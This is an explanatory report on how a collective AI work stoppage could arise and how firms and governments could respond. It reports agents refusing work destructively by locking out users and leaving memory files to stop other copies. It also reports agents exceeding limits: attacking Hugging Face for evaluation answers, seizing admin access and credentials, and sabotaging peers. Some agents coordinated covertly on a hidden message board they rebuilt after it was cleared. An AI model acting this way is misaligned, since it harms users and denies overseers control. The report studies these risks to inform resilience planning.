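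There was no public report of an AI work stoppage as of late November 2026, and the closest cases are small. *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively* (hadad, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, criticizes AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email and code) that do more than decline a request. One agent locked a user out of a startup's AI system for more than 24 hours. Some wrote memory files to prevent other copies from completing a task. The post relies on other people's accounts, and none of these cases involved many systems stopping at once.

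Some agents have the opposite fault and don't stop when they should. Vals AI's *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can’t Get?* (2026) describes a test in which six assistants tried to recover £350 for a train ticket after the claim deadline by writing to simulated recipients, who replied. In 15 simulated days, Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages, 69 of them to government officials, councillors and the press, and three assistants threatened to go to court.

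Developers have partly encouraged this persistence. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *How three OpenAI agent collectives formed and fell over three months* (2026), a summary of a podcast, OpenAI designed one model to keep going even when its task was impossible. A model trained this way seems less likely to refuse dull work, though the refund test did not involve work that an agent might object to.

### The experiment on overworked agents

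In early 2026, Andrew Hall of Stanford, Alex Imas of Chicago and Jeremy Nguyen of Swinburne tested whether bad working conditions change the political attitudes that AI agents express. They ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and published the results as *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* on the website of Hall's research lab, Free Systems.

The researchers told each agent that it was "Worker C" on a team of four and had to summarize a technical document according to strict rules. They varied four conditions independently:

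- **The work.** Half the agents got clear feedback and quick acceptance. For the other half, the manager rejected adequate work through five or six rounds without explaining what was wrong.
- **The pay.** All four workers received equal credits, or the credits differed according to performance, a coin flip or a rule that favoured a human-operated system.
- **The manager.** The manager was either respectful or curt.
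- **The stakes.** Half the agents learned that poor performers might be "shut down and replaced", and the other half heard nothing about consequences.

These conditions make 32 combinations, so an even split would have put 115 sessions in each. Every agent then answered survey questions on a scale from 1 to 7 and wrote tweets and opinion articles about its experience.

Agents that had done the repetitive work were more likely to question the legitimacy of the system. The shift was 2 to 5 percent of the scale, or roughly 0.1 to 0.3 points. Measured in standard deviations, the largest shift was 0.6, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 73 percent of its agents that had done the repetitive work would have rated the system below the average for its other agents. The shift looks large in standard deviations and small in points because agents in the same condition gave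 similar answers.

Claude also became more favourable to redistribution and labour unions after the repetitive work, but the other two models did not. Neither pay nor how the manager treated the agents made much difference.

The researchers did not report any agent stopping work. They suggested that agents with these attitudes might shirk or sabotage their tasks, but left that question for later research. In June 2026, Hall told Gilson (2026), in *A ‘Radical’ Lab Races to Study AI’s Impact on Democracy*, that his lab still wanted to connect the attitudes to behaviour. Mint's news article *Can AI agents of the world unite?* compared the agents to workers who had just discovered Karl Marx, although the shift was only 0.3 points.

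The attitudes may also not be stable opinions. Hall and his colleagues described the agents as adopting the persona of someone who does that kind of work, and found signs that some agents knew they were in a study. The experiment is therefore a reason to watch how agents behave under bad conditions, but it isn't evidence that a stoppage is likely.

### Why copies might refuse together

Human strikers have to persuade each other, which took PATCO years. Copies of an AI model may not need persuading because they share the same weights, the stored numbers that define a trained model. If training makes a model refuse a kind of work, every copy will tend to refuse it.

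Developers already train models to reject certain dangerous requests, and copies of a model in thousands of separate conversations reject them without communicating. An unwanted refusal could appear across copies in the same way, because they share weights.

Whether AI copies refuse because of a shared cause matters more than how often each one refuses. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies and each has a 1 percent chance of refusing on a given day. If the causes are unrelated, about ten copies refuse each day, and the company hardly notices. If all the copies respond to a single cause that occurs on one day in a hundred, the average is still ten refusals a day, but all 1,000 copies stop on the same day.

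Copies of a model can still behave differently, because each has its own instructions and history, and most models include some randomness in their answers. A joint refusal would therefore usually need a common trigger as well as common weights. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes two ways a trigger could reach many copies. Agents could pass an idea to each other, or all encounter it in a shared place, such as a company's code or a popular website.

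Firms often give their agents other things in common. For example, Anthropic gave a group of 45 agents an identical prompt and a shared forum when it tested them on finding security flaws in software. An idea posted on that forum could have reached every agent.

The best evidence of agents misbehaving together comes from OpenAI, whose agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 to get answers to an evaluation. Some agents justified continuing the attack by saying their peers were doing it, and Anderson knew of no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others. According to 24/7 Wall St., only about 700 of the 1,200 agents took part, even though they shared a message board. If the same share of agents stopped work, the owner would still have about two-fifths of them.

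The agents at OpenAI pursued their assigned goal by forbidden means rather than refusing it. They probably found the message board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it may have reached the agents most open to its influence. OpenAI had also turned off its monitoring and weakened the models' refusals for the tests. Anderson cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues that found the spread of bad ideas between agents easy to limit for now.

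An outsider could also cause a stoppage on purpose. hadad points out that if an agent locks out users who appear to be doing something terrible, an attacker only has to frame a user, perhaps with a planted file or a crafted email. If thousands of agents read the same file, one attacker could stop all of them. Arguing with the agents might not help, because developers train models to keep refusing when someone pushes back.

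### Restoring the systems from backup

Peter McCluskey argued in June 2026 on his blog, Bayesian Investor, that AI systems would struggle to gain the bargaining power of human workers. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees had influenced the company's management by threatening to resign. He thought AI systems that tried something similar would fail because the company would restore them from backups. To succeed, they would have to get the restored copies to join them or rely mainly on help from people.

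McCluskey argued that AI systems could not easily organize because they had little ability to make their goals last and had difficulty reaching other copies through a channel the company didn't control.

He later corrected the second reason after learning that, when he wrote the post, many of OpenAI's agents had already been communicating with each other for a month without any human noticing. The timing is consistent with a 24/7 Wall St. report that the agents were passing messages through a shared software store by 12 May.

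The argument about backups still holds despite the correction. A model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, and its memory of the current task exists only in that session, so a new session starts from the same weights without that history. If something in the session caused the refusal, a restart removes the cause. In other cases, whether a restart works depends on where the refusal came from.

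| Source of the refusal | What would remove it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One running session | Start a new session | The new copy meets the same task and refuses again |
| Notes that agents save for later copies | Delete the notes, then restart | The company also loses useful instructions |
| Shared files, message boards or websites | Clean or block them, then restart | Agents create a new channel |
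| The weights | Change the model or retrain it | Restarting the same model has no effect |

Hall, Imas and Nguyen tested the role of notes in a smaller follow-up of 320 sessions. Agents wrote a short note for a future copy of themselves, and new agents read those notes before doing the easier version of the work. Notes from overworked agents shifted the new agents' attitudes on average, even though the new agents had been treated well. Free Systems calls this result preliminary. The researchers had also asked for the notes, so the result doesn't show that agents would start such a campaign themselves.

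The notes were rarely political, which would make harmful ones hard to find. One from Gemini 3 Pro warned its successor about arbitrary rules and advised it to look for a way to be heard. A company searching for calls to strike could have missed this note, because it told the successor to "simply execute the task as given" if there was no way to be heard.

Shared channels are harder to clean than notes. OpenAI cleared the agents' first message board without knowing it existed, and according to Anderson the agents eventually set it up again. Agents' plans can therefore outlast the sessions that produced them, which also makes McCluskey's first reason weaker than he thought. But a company that knew about the board could have blocked it, and a restart works much better when someone has identified what to remove.

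To find the source of a refusal, a company can start a fresh copy of the system on a computer without saved notes or network access, then give it the disputed task and an ordinary one. If the copy does both, the cause was probably in the old session, the notes or a shared channel. If it refuses only the disputed task, something about that task triggers the refusal. If it refuses both, the cause is probably in the weights.

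Restarting can help a little even when the weights are partly responsible. If a fresh copy refuses a task 30 percent of the time, the company can start about 1,430 copies and keep the 1,000 or so that work. If it refuses 99 percent of the time, the company would have to start about 100,000 to get as many.

The whole argument also assumes that people still control the accounts and computers they need for a restart. The user at the startup was locked out for more than a day. 24/7 Wall St. reports that another group of OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to a research cluster and obtained 956 passwords and digital keys. A company is much better placed to use its backups if its agents can't reach them or their passwords.

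Restoring an AI system from a backup would not undo help it had already received from people. McCluskey imagined a system that persuades a few well-known bloggers to call for a boycott because someone at the company has lied to it. He was unsure whether such a boycott would be good, and expected companies to respond by training later models to be more subservient. That retraining would change the weights, so it could also end a refusal that persisted after a restart.

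### Changing the model

If the refusal comes from the model's weights, the owner has to replace the model with a different one or with people. Nobody has yet had to do this during a stoppage, so the judgments in the table are rough.

| Substitute | Time needed | Quality lost | Chance that it also refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version of the same model | Hours, if the company can still run it | Usually small | Low if the refusal came with the latest version, otherwise high |
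| Rival company's model | Minutes if the firm has prepared, weeks if not | Small for most tasks | Lower, but the causes may overlap |
| Open-weight model | Days, mostly to find computers and test it | Larger on difficult tasks | Lower, and the user can retrain it |
| People | Hours for current staff, months for recruits | Mostly speed | Low, unless staff reject the extra work |

An earlier version of the refusing model has a record of doing the same work, and its owner can run it on the computers that the refusing model no longer needs. It may also be safer than a newer one. Anderson expects accounts of the Hugging Face attack to enter the data that developers use to train future models, which could make later models a little more likely to form groups of their own. A version from before the attack could not have learned from it.

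Restoring an earlier version of an AI system does not help if the cause of the refusal is older than that version. Hall suggested to Gilson that overworked agents were drawing on the complaints about capitalism in their training data, much of it from the discussion site Reddit. Developers have trained many generations of models on that kind of writing, so a refusal that came from it could appear in an old version as easily as in a new one.

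A rival's model has different weights but probably learned from much of the same text. In the overwork experiment, models from three companies became more doubtful about the system, though only Claude changed its views on unions and redistribution. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic have also coordinated without permission. This suggests that rival models could share a tendency to different degrees.

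How quickly a customer can replace an AI system depends on its preparations. A firm that already uses two AI suppliers can move work from one to the other by changing a setting. A firm without a second supplier may need a new contract, a security review and new instructions for the replacement model. In the March 2026 newsletter *Claude Code, Claude Cowork and Codex #5*, thezvi hoped that the US Department of War would use several AI suppliers, as it does for aircraft, so that it would not depend on any one of them.

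A single customer can switch AI suppliers quickly, but a large supplier's customers cannot all switch on the same day because they could overwhelm its rivals. Suppose three suppliers each handle 100 units of work a day and could handle at most 115. If one supplier's models stop, the other two can take on 30 units between them, less than a third of the missing work. They could rent the first supplier's idle computers, but agreeing terms and moving a model onto them would take time.

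The owner should also shut down the refusing agents before bringing in substitutes. In an Anthropic experiment described by Anderson, agents with conflicting goals worked on the same codebase, and some tried to shut down or sabotage the others. Agents that had stopped work but were still running could similarly interfere with their substitutes.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights so that anyone can run it. No company can withdraw a copy that a firm has already downloaded. Open-weight models usually trail the strongest proprietary ones, which matters little for sorting customer emails but much more for difficult programming. The firm also needs enough powerful computers, and rented ones may be scarce if many firms need them at once.

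The user has more control over an open-weight model than over a rival's. If an open-weight model refuses to work, the user can retrain it, and its safeguards are often easy to remove. Anderson regards this as a danger because open-weight models rely on refusals to prevent misuse, but it would help a user during a stoppage. Some open-weight models could still inherit a tendency to refuse work. Developers sometimes train one model on text written by another, and Anderson warns that this may pass on hidden tendencies even when developers filter the text.

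### Falling back on people

People can replace AI systems more easily when the systems do only a small part of the work. The analyst Dylan Patel, quoted by thezvi, estimated that 4 percent of public commits (saved changes) on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, carried the label of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. He expected that share to exceed 20 percent by the end of 2026. Claude Code's true share was already above 4 percent, because many people use it without the label.

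If AI systems that did a share *a* of the work stop, the remaining people must produce 1 / (1 − *a*) times their normal output to replace them. That is 1.04 times at 4 percent, 1.25 times at 20 percent, which a long working day would cover, and five times at 80 percent. The substitute controllers of 1981 reached 1.6 to 1.9 times normal output per head, and the same increase could replace AI systems that did about 38 to 47 percent of the work.

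These figures treat all output as equally necessary, but AI systems do some work that nobody would have paid a person to do. A firm that lost its AI systems might return to the amount of software it wrote a few years earlier. Its customers accepted that amount then, but they might be less patient now if they had come to depend on the additional work.

People may also have become worse at the job. Harvard Business School's AI Institute has asked whether working with a seemingly perfect AI partner slowly erodes the skill and attention that people need to oversee it. In a field experiment with recruiters, its researcher Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested what happens as the quality of AI help improves. A stoppage would force people who had merely stopped paying attention to start again, but those who had lost the skill would need time to recover it.

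An out-of-practice programmer or accountant could work more slowly and leave a wider margin for error, as the supervisors at O'Hare did in 1981. But those supervisors had once learned the job in full, while a growing number of office workers will have learned theirs with AI. If a tenth of a firm's staff leave each year and their replacements have never done the work without AI, after five years only 59 percent of the staff will have done it without AI.

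An insurance company shows how this affects the delivered share. The company decides 1,000 claims a day. Its AI systems decide 800, and 20 employees decide the other 200, ten each. Ten more employees check the AI systems' decisions.

1. The AI systems refuse to work, and no other model is available. The 20 employees still decide 200 claims, so the delivered share is 20 percent.
2. The ten checkers start deciding claims. They are out of practice and manage six a day each, which adds 60 claims and raises the share to 26 percent.
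3. All 30 employees work twelve hours a day instead of eight. If they keep up their pace, they decide 390 claims, or 39 percent.
4. The company hires 20 temporary workers. The experienced employees spend two hours a day training them for two weeks, which costs 50 claims a day and cuts the share to 34 percent.
5. After two weeks the training ends and each temporary worker decides five claims a day. The company now decides 490 claims, or 49 percent.

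The company reaches almost half its normal output, but its backlog grows by 660 claims a day during the training, or 6,600 over ten working days. That is more than a week of normal work.

If customers will accept half the normal service for a few weeks, the company is 110 claims a day short at the third step. It could pay the 110 smallest claims without examining them. If they average $100 each, this would add at most $11,000 a day to its costs, and less if, as is probable, most of the claims would have been valid.

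The company could also prepare by having its checkers decide some claims by hand every week, much as the FAA recertified its managers before the 1981 strike. If practice kept them at nine claims a day instead of six, the delivered share at the third step would be 43.5 percent instead of 39. If the checkers had never learned to decide claims at all, the share would be 30 percent.

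## Emergency powers and tolerance of disruption in an AI stoppage

If an insurance company's AI systems refused to decide claims, the company could ask its staff to work longer hours, but neither it nor a government could fine the systems or stop their pay. Where government penalties worked on strikers between 1926 and 1981, they worked because strikers had jobs, savings and liberty to lose.

### Whom the old penalties would reach

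| Penalty | Whom it fell on in the strikes | Whom it would fall on in an AI stoppage |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | About 11,400 controllers in 1981 | Nobody, though the owner could retire the model |
| Fines | The controllers' union, at up to $1 million a day | A developer, cloud operator or customer that disobeyed an order |
| Jail | A few local union leaders in 1981 | Executives and staff who disobeyed an order |
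| Lost pay | All the strikers | The developer, through lost sales |
| Court order to return | Unions and strikers, who mostly ignored it | The developer, which might not know how to obey |

Lost pay is probably the most important difference between a human strike and an AI stoppage. In 1926 the British unions were running short of money within nine days, which helped to end the strike. An AI system has no rent to pay, so a long stoppage would hurt only its owner and the owner's customers. A government therefore couldn't rely on lost pay to end the stoppage, as it can hope to do with human strikers.

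A threat in an AI system's instructions might still change its behaviour, since the system learned from what people have written about threats. But the owner could try this kind of prompting without any help from the law.

A court could order the developer to make its model work again. The developer might try to comply and fail, much as the postal unions' leaders failed when they urged their members to return to work in March 1970. Unlike those leaders, the developer could retrain the model, though that takes time and skilled staff.

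The law can also apply to those staff, who may have views of their own. In March 2026 employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, their employers' competitor, in a dispute with the US Defense Department, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. If engineers thought an AI system had good reason to refuse work, some might decline to retrain it, and British emergency regulations could not forbid them to strike.

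### Powers to order supply

The American Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closest to a power to order AI work. It lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and put them ahead of other orders. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities to national defence, which the Act defines broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure.

The Act covers only companies that the president finds capable of doing the work, and it exempts contracts of employment. The president could not use it to order an engineer to retrain a model, just as British ministers could not conscript train drivers under the 1920 Act. It would also do little against a developer whose only good model refused to work.

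The president could get more from the Act by using it on the refusing model's competitors. He could order a rival developer to serve hospitals and power companies first, or order a cloud operator to give that rival the computers left idle by the stoppage.

In the earlier example of three equal suppliers, the two still working could handle 230 of the usual 300 units of work a day. If a quarter of the usual work is urgent, they could do those 75 units three times over. The hard part would be deciding which work is urgent. In 1981 the FAA needed about 20 people working full time to divide flights among some 400 carriers, and AI suppliers have far more customers than that.

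British ministers could use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 if the effects of a stoppage threatened serious harm, for example by interrupting payments or health services. They could make regulations to requisition property, including data centres, but this would help only if they had another model to run there. The Act's protection for strikes would presumably not cover software, so ministers could order a company to shut down systems that had stopped work.

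Britain's financial regulators have a narrower power. The Treasury can designate a technology company as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten financial stability, and the regulators can then direct the company to take specified steps. Like an American court, they could order a developer to restore its service without knowing whether the developer was able to do so.

### Powers to restrict or shut down

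Most of the newer AI laws are meant to stop dangerous systems, so they offer little to a government that wants a system to start again.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a model's refusals endangered the public, the Commission could perhaps require the developer to correct them. It cannot order a developer to keep supplying a model, or order a rival to replace it.

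The United States showed in June 2026 how quickly a government can take an AI model out of use. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order under export control law to deny its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and the company could not check its users' nationality. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company was disabling both models for everyone.

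A letter from the government was enough to make a commercial model unavailable worldwide, which the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls an escalation in the use of export controls. Nobody has a comparable way to make a model resume work.

### The order to replace Claude

The dispute between the Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, and Anthropic is the best recent example of a government ordering the replacement of an AI supplier. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused two, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal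 autonomous warfare.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until five o'clock on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he warned, he would declare it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

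Anthropic did not agree. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products at once, but gave departments such as Defense six months to phase them out. Hegseth also barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company. The department later narrowed the ban to cover only work on defence contracts.

Civilian agencies acted quickly on Trump's order. The General Services Administration, which runs an AI platform for other agencies, suspended Claude the same day, and so did the federal personnel office. The Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week.

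The military took months to remove Claude. Fortune (2026) reported in March that defence and national security platforms already used it widely. *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026) describes instructions to remove it first from systems supporting critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and missile defence. Starting with those systems makes sense if officials fear sabotage. In a stoppage, officials would want to restore them or move them to a substitute first.

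The department's chief information officer set a limit of 180 days in early March, then restarted the count with a nearly identical memo on 2 April. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports that the deadline moved from 27 August to 2 September and then to 29 September. The Air Force issued its own one-page order on 21 May, seven weeks after the second memo. Its research laboratory formally notified contractors on 9 July, 98 days into the 180, although some had apparently heard earlier.

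Contractors then had 23 days to report every use of Anthropic's products. According to Breaking Defense, this was difficult because software companies build on each other's products, so a firm may not know that a program it bought relies on Claude.

The armed forces also kept using Claude in the meantime. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost on a partisan site, cites a CNBC report that Claude supported operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. It also quotes Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, who said on 20 November that the department was not using Claude for "war activities" or for its supply chain. His answer suggests that the department had largely succeeded in removing Claude, but it does not rule out other uses.

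OpenAI announced a deal with the department on the day Trump excluded Anthropic, and by 1 May eight companies, including Google and xAI, had agreed to supply its classified systems, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that OpenAI first accepted the department's terms but, after protests from the public and its own staff, added limits on surveillance like those Anthropic had wanted.

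### What the courts decided

Hegseth had excluded Anthropic under two statutes, and two courts reached opposite results. On 27 August Lin ruled that he had broken the first, which concerns sabotage by an adversary, and had unlawfully punished the company for criticizing the government. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which the Clearinghouse listed as ongoing in November. Until Anthropic wins in the appeals court too, contractors face legal risk if they use Claude in defence work, despite Lin's ruling.

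The appeals court had to consider something close to an AI work stoppage. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the government produced evidence of Claude refusing researchers' questions at one agency and argued that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during a military operation. The majority found this fear reasonable. It also held that the 2018 Act does not require malice, and that the law is concerned with "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

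The evidence of refusals was thin. Lin found that the agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic had promptly worked to fix the problem. But if a supplier's models really did stop work, a federal agency could probably exclude the supplier under the 2018 Act without finding out why they had stopped, though it would still have to find a substitute.

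Lin's findings also show why a refusal could take a long time to fix. Once Anthropic has supplied a model to the department's systems, it can't alter the model, shut it down or see how people use it. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic must train a new model, which cloud operators and the department test before anyone may use it. The same limits that protect the department from interference by a supplier also prevent the supplier from stepping in to help.

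Conditions for the changeover were unusually good. Claude kept working throughout, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help move the department to another supplier. The government chose the date and had several replacements available, but still allowed seven months. In an AI stoppage, the old system would stop before the new one was ready.

### How much disruption financial firms must withstand

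Nobody measured the tolerated minimum in the strikes of 1926, 1970 and 1981, but British banks and insurers must now set a similar limit in advance. Under rules that took effect in March 2022, they identify their important business services, such as payments, and set an impact tolerance for each. This is the most disruption the service could undergo before customers or the financial system suffered intolerable harm, and it must specify a length of time. Since the end of March 2025, firms have had to be able to stay within their tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios.

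The insurer from the earlier example receives 1,000 claims a day. With its AI systems stopped and all 30 employees working twelve-hour days, it decides 390, so the backlog grows by 610 a day. If the insurer has set its tolerance at 5,000 undecided claims, the backlog will exceed that on the ninth day.

If the company can move the work to a second AI supplier after three days, the backlog peaks at 1,830 claims, well within the tolerance. The ten checkers return to checking, the new systems decide 800 claims a day, and the other 20 employees keep working long hours and decide 300. This reduces the backlog by 100 claims a day, so the company needs nearly four weeks to catch up.

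The EU approaches the same problem through contracts. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to prepare an exit plan for each technology service that supports a critical function. A firm must identify alternatives, test its plan and be able to leave a supplier without disrupting its business. The contract must also provide for a transition period in which the supplier continues the service.

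That last requirement protects a firm whose supplier goes bankrupt slowly or raises its prices. It helps much less in a stoppage, because the supplier could keep its computers running, as the contract requires, while the model on them refused to work.

Both sets of rules also apply to each firm separately. Fifty banks might each pass a test of switching to the same rival supplier, even though it could not take all of them at once. Firms' boards also set the tolerances that regulators require, and they may misjudge how long customers will put up with a delay.

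### What happened when AI services disappeared

Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 three days after it went on sale. The export controls ended on 30 June, which was 18 days after the withdrawal according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Access returned on 1 July.

Most users could still use another model. The Estonian magazine Arvutimaailm's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* reports that new sessions went to the user's default model or to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that the order did not affect. Sessions already running on Fable 5 ended in an error, and other companies' software that called it directly stopped working until its programmers chose another model. Anthropic offered partial refunds to people who had bought or upgraded a subscription between 9 and 14 June. The Vietnamese VTC News report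 *Người dùng Claude Fable 5 chật vật đòi tiền từ Anthropic* found that customers in the EU got their money back more easily because EU law gives them 14 days to cancel.

The government and Anthropic restored service in order of priority, as the American Post Office did in 1970. A group of US organizations regained Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, on 26 June, and the public got Fable 5 back five days later. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 returned with a new filter that blocked the technique behind the government's concern more than 99 percent of the time but flagged harmless programming requests more often.

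The episode is weak evidence that people would tolerate a stoppage, because few businesses could have come to depend on the model within three days. It did show that dependence on AI crosses borders. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, said the suspension had affected British customers and raised the question of technological sovereignty. None of the British powers described above could have restored the model.

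One of the few attempts to measure the effect of withdrawing an AI service comes from Italy, where OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in the spring of 2023 after the data protection authority objected to it. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used GitHub activity to compare programmers in Italy with others in Europe. They first estimated that Italian output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. The quick recovery may partly reflect renewed access to ChatGPT, since many Italians had turned to tools that hide a user's location. Those tools would not help in an AI stoppage, because every copy of the AI would refuse to work wherever the user appeared to be.

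With a larger sample, the two economists later found a more complicated effect. Experienced programmers got less routine work done during the ban, but less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code. The ban came only four months after ChatGPT's release, so it mainly shows that early users could manage without it.

AI outages have been much shorter. On 11 December 2024 a faulty software change took ChatGPT and OpenAI's other services down for a little over four hours. In June 2025 OpenAI's users saw errors for more than ten hours. Most office work can wait that long, and users had good reason to expect the service back the same day. Nobody could promise that in a stoppage, so people would start looking for substitutes sooner.

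OpenAI's September 2026 pause on tool use by its most capable models resembled a partial stoppage. A model without tools can still answer questions, but it can't run programs or send emails, so agents lose most of their usefulness. The pause also covered training and testing, and it is unclear how far it extended to paying customers.

### Shallow or deepening dependence

The main argument that society could still cope with a stoppage is that people have quickly stopped using one system or switched to another. Federal agencies dropped Claude within days, and Fable 5's users moved to an older model overnight. Most organizations ran without these systems a few years ago and still employ people who remember how to work without them.

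But the agencies had other suppliers, and nobody published a measure of the work they lost. Fable 5's users moved to another Claude model, which they could not have done if all of Anthropic's models had refused. Both cases show that one model can be replaced while the others still work.

The slow removal of Claude from some organizations is evidence that dependence on it is deepening. Defense agencies began using Claude only in 2024, yet by July 2026 the Air Force's research laboratory was asking contractors to search all their systems for it, and Breaking Defense warned that firms might not realize which of their programs relied on it. Civilian businesses are forming similar connections. Anthropic has announced an alliance with the technology company DXC to build Claude into systems that banks and airlines rely on, and Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian company, plans to give it to 50,000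 of its employees.

A firm can depend on AI lightly in one department and heavily in another. A bank's staff might go back to writing their own emails within an afternoon, while its fraud checks stop because a supplier's supplier used the refusing model. Hidden uses are more dangerous because a firm can't set a tolerance for disruption or write an exit plan for a system it doesn't know it relies on.

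Companies could find many of these uses by switching their AI systems off for a working day they choose and recording what stopped. The Air Force's research laboratory instead asked contractors to fill in a form.
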